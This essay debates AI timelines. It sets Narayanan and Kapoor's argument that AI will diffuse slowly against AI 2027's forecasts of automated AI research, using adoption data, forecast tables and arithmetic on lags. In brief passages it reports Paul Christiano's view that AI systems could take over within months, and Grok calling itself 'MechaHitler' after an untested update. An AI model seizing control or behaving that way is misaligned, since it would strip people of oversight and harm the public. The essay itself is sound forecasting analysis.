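Narayanan and Kapoor describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop, which Kline and Rosenberg would have accepted. Showing that the linear model is false therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because better methods shorten only one part of each round of the loop. The total time depends on how many rounds the loop needs and how long each one takes, so a critic has to show that the rounds will become much shorter or fewer.

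Their evidence is strongest for fields where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 applications that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used statistical techniques that were decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn the doctor. Outside such fields, they rely more on analogy with electricity, computers and the internet, and three cases can't establish how long the next technology will take. Their analysis also excludes military AI.

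### Does AI have to follow the old path?

Adoption has become faster since Edison's time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. This is a problem for the first premise if the important lag is the time until people start using a technology.

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Before GPT-5, for instance, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a thinking model on any given day, although OpenAI had offered such models for nearly a year. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. It has since grown far larger, so that slowdown didn't last. But the first premise still holds for the reorganisation of work,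 which has barely started. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly, since nobody has to wait for computers to get cheaper, as many early internet users did.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, argued against the second premise. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. He thinks tools like the sepsis predictor are the wrong comparison. A hospital that wanted one had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can just type in the plan. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their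 institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that gives a different impression. Most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors can also be sued for bad decisions, so letting a chatbot decide is a much bigger step than asking it. Alexander is probably right that general-purpose AI can skip some of the product-building and purchasing that older software required, but the steps that depend on liability and regulation remain.

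Alexander also argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace. In July 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back. Self-driving cars are a counterexample. Uber and Cruise were less careful than Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly why they fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and regulators revoked Cruise's licence. Bold companies may set the pace where mistakes do little harm, but regulators can stop them when lives are at risk.

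On self-driving cars themselves, he replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The two decades thus reflect how much data AI systems have needed, and he sees no reason future systems should need as much. In the example above, a system that needed a thousandth of the driving would skip three of the six rounds and save nine years.

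This would help engineers teach a car to drive, but they also have to show that it is safe. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every hundred million miles driven, so a company's cars have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that they kill fewer people, however quickly the cars learn. Regulators can license a teenager after a short test because they already know how often teenagers crash.

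### When the product does the research

AI that helps to build better AI is the most serious challenge to the third premise. AI Futures Project writers expect the most important early adopters to be the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. An AI company has expert staff, few regulators to satisfy and immediate access to its own newest model. It can therefore quickly use that model in its research, and each improvement can make the next one come sooner.

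Suppose reaching some level of AI would take ten more years of research at the old pace. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speed stays constant, the research takes about six years. If the speed starts at 1.7 times the old pace and doubles every year, the research takes about two years and four months. But if half of the ten years consists of real-world trials that AI can't speed up, the total can't fall below five years.

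The figure of 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by members of the *AI 2027* team. They started from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

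Nine months earlier, the speed-up seemed much smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that coding models made work perhaps 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. These rough estimates by different people suggest the speed-up is growing, but they can't show whether it will keep growing.

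According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Progress has sped up far less, which suggests that other work is now holding it back. If slightly under half of the work had become eight times faster and the rest hadn't changed, the work as a whole would be 1.7 times faster. Making that part instant would raise this only to about 1.9 times. The figures measure different things, so this is only an illustration. For a much larger speed-up, AI would also have to speed up the rest of the work, including choosing and running experiments.

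Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen soon. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than have only the best human researchers, working without AI. Nathan Lambert is more doubtful. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but argues that it won't lead to a fast takeoff, in which capabilities increase greatly in a short time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the same question, notes that AI is already integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming.

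Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them, so even full automation wouldn't settle the argument with them. Alexander answers that a superintelligent AI could help overcome those obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This might reduce paperwork, but it would do much less to speed up drug trials like rentosertib's.

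Members of both camps narrowed their disagreement in a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that, in that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

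*AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will reach AGI by automating their own research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman likewise asks whether developers can create AGI without leaving the "ivory tower". Later rounds of the loop can become very short if it stays inside an AI company, but many will still take months or years if it runs through hospitals, roads and other companies' offices. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

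### Slow diffusion or missing capabilities?

Patel rejects a different part of the staged argument, the diffusion lag. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls it "cope", a comforting excuse, and argues that companies had been slow to use AI outside coding because the models couldn't yet do most jobs. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and that an AI that could do what they do should be even easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer who liked one copy could hire a thousand more without interviewing them.

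Patel thought the models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. A human assistant learns such things from a few comments, while a company would have to build a new training process for each one.

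Amodei agreed that the models of February 2026 were not equivalent to human workers, but he insisted that diffusion lags were real. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which is as easy for a developer to set up at a large company as at a start-up. Large companies still adopted such products many months later than start-ups because they had to complete legal and security reviews, approve a budget and explain the tool to thousands of developers. Missing capabilities can't easily explain the delay, since both groups could buy the same model, though large companies may also have older software that is harder for AI to work with.

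Amodei's example supports a lag of months, far shorter than the decades in the staged argument. Patel's view implies that slow uptake now is a poor guide to uptake later, but it doesn't require AI to transform the economy soon. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. If AI can do whole jobs in 2032, a forecaster who expects a further 30-year lag will predict large effects in 2062, while someone who agrees with Patel might predict them by 2035.

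One way to separate the two explanations is to track use while the model stays the same. If use rises as people learn and companies change their rules, diffusion was holding it back. If use rises mainly when a better model comes out, the earlier models probably lacked something. Product design can also hold use back, as it did with thinking models.

### What changed in 2026

Forecasts of AI capability shifted by years between 2025 and 2026. The table shows forecasts by the *AI 2027* team, which also changed the milestones it was forecasting. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

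| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
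| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the team preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This method measures part of the feedback loop directly, whereas the team's earlier one relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete.

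The AI 2027 team's estimates of how fast AI is moving vary by measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. But in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be correct, since a company can do research faster before the results appear in its products.

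Others also changed their minds after the METR report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a breakthrough in capabilities should not make people more sceptical of their view. In May 2026, they restated their argument about jobs, which still rests on the many steps between a new capability and its economic impact. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them on this point, because American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. The investment firm Citadel Securities made a similar argument, and *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026),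 a blog post, quotes its warning against assuming that self-improving AI will also spread through the economy at a self-accelerating rate.

However, the two camps' shared expectations about capabilities now look too cautious. They had agreed that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. By May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues saw "mounting evidence" that AI agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. The camps had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in November 2026 a model produced the main ideas for the new spanning-tree algorithm with very little human help. Neither development shows how soon AI will transform hospitals or factories, but together they make it risky to base an economic forecast on confident claims about what AI cannot do.

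### Starting the clock

Even someone who accepts all three premises has to choose a starting date. Suppose the correct lag is 30 years.

| Starting date | Reason for choosing it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2042 |
| 2017 | Researchers at Google publish the transformer | 2047 |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 2052 |
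| 2030 | AI becomes able to do most human work, on one supposed forecast | 2060 |

The forecasts differ by 18 years even though every row uses the same lag. The right starting date is the date of the AI event that best matches the starting point of the historical lag.

David's lag of nearly 40 years starts with Edison's power station, which was a commercial service. ChatGPT is a reasonable counterpart, and counting 40 years from its release gives about 2062. But someone could also count electricity's lag from 1831, when Faraday discovered the effect behind the generator, and get about 90 years. AI's lag would then have to start from an equally early discovery. Counting from the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, would give 2048. The longer lag gives an earlier forecast because the count starts so much earlier.

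Adding either lag to 2030 would start the count at the wrong point. Factories began adopting electrical technology while engineers were still improving it, and David's 40 years include much of that improvement. A date when AI becomes "capable" is more like the date when electric motors became good enough for most factory work, which came well after Edison's station opened.

### Counting the same years twice

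A second problem with adding a whole historical lag to a future capability date is that some stages in that lag have already started. Suppose past technologies took 30 years to go from a working prototype to wide use, with 12 years before the first sale and 18 years of diffusion after it. A forecaster expects AI to be able to do most work by 2030, adds 30 years and gets 2060.

But people have been able to use AI products since at least 2022, so by 2030 the 12 years before the first sale and eight of the 18 years of diffusion will have passed. The forecaster counted those 20 years twice. Only ten years of diffusion will remain after 2030, so the forecast should be 2040.

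The correction assumes that everything people learn before 2030 will still be useful afterwards. Companies that have given AI systems access to their records and trained their staff won't have to begin again when a better model arrives. But a regulator may require new trials, and a firm that arranged its work around human supervision of AI may have to rearrange it. If half of the eight years has to be repeated, the forecast becomes 2044. Even if diffusion has to start from nothing in 2030, the forecast is 2048, 12 years earlier than the original.

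Narayanan and Kapoor make neither error, because they don't add a fixed lag to a capability date. Alexander complained that they wouldn't commit to any date for transformative AI. He said he was guessing when he inferred 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor did predict in the joint statement that humans would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Someone can accept their account of slow loops without accepting that number, since slow loops could take 20 years.

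### Two forecasts instead of one

Forecasts are clearer if they separate when AI will reach some capability from how long each economic effect will take after that. Amodei does this because he has to order computing power a year or two in advance. In February 2026 his hunch was that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five. Together, these estimates put that revenue between about 2028 and 2034.

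Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and at that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Even if he were right about AI's capabilities, misjudging their diffusion by a year could ruin the company.

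The lag also depends on which effect someone is forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. So even if AI takes 20 years to change most jobs, it could cause serious harm sooner.

The table lists observations that would help decide between the two sides. The first is mainly about capability, and the others are about economic effects.

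| What to observe | Favours decades | Favours years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research at AI companies | It levels off at about twice the old rate | It keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research |
| Large companies and start-ups using the same tool | Large companies stay years behind | The gap is a few months and shrinking |
| Output after a better model arrives | It rises only after a long reorganisation | It rises soon, with little reorganisation |
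| Driverless cars, drug trials and factory trials | Each round takes as long as before | Rounds become shorter, or fewer of them fail |
| Spending on AI | It stays tiny compared with wages | It reaches trillions of dollars a year |

The first observation could favour short timelines while the rest favour long ones. AI companies might automate their research in 2027 while hospitals still take years to run a clinical trial. In that case, *AI 2027* would have been right about the capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor about many of its effects.

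Average economic growth in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether AI research had been automated. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball warns that automated research could greatly accelerate AI while most of the public and policymakers fail to notice, especially at first. Critics would then say that the promised automation had changed nothing. Average growth would count against a forecast of an immediate boom, but it is also what a forecaster would predict if they expected automated research in 2027 and large economic effects in 2032.
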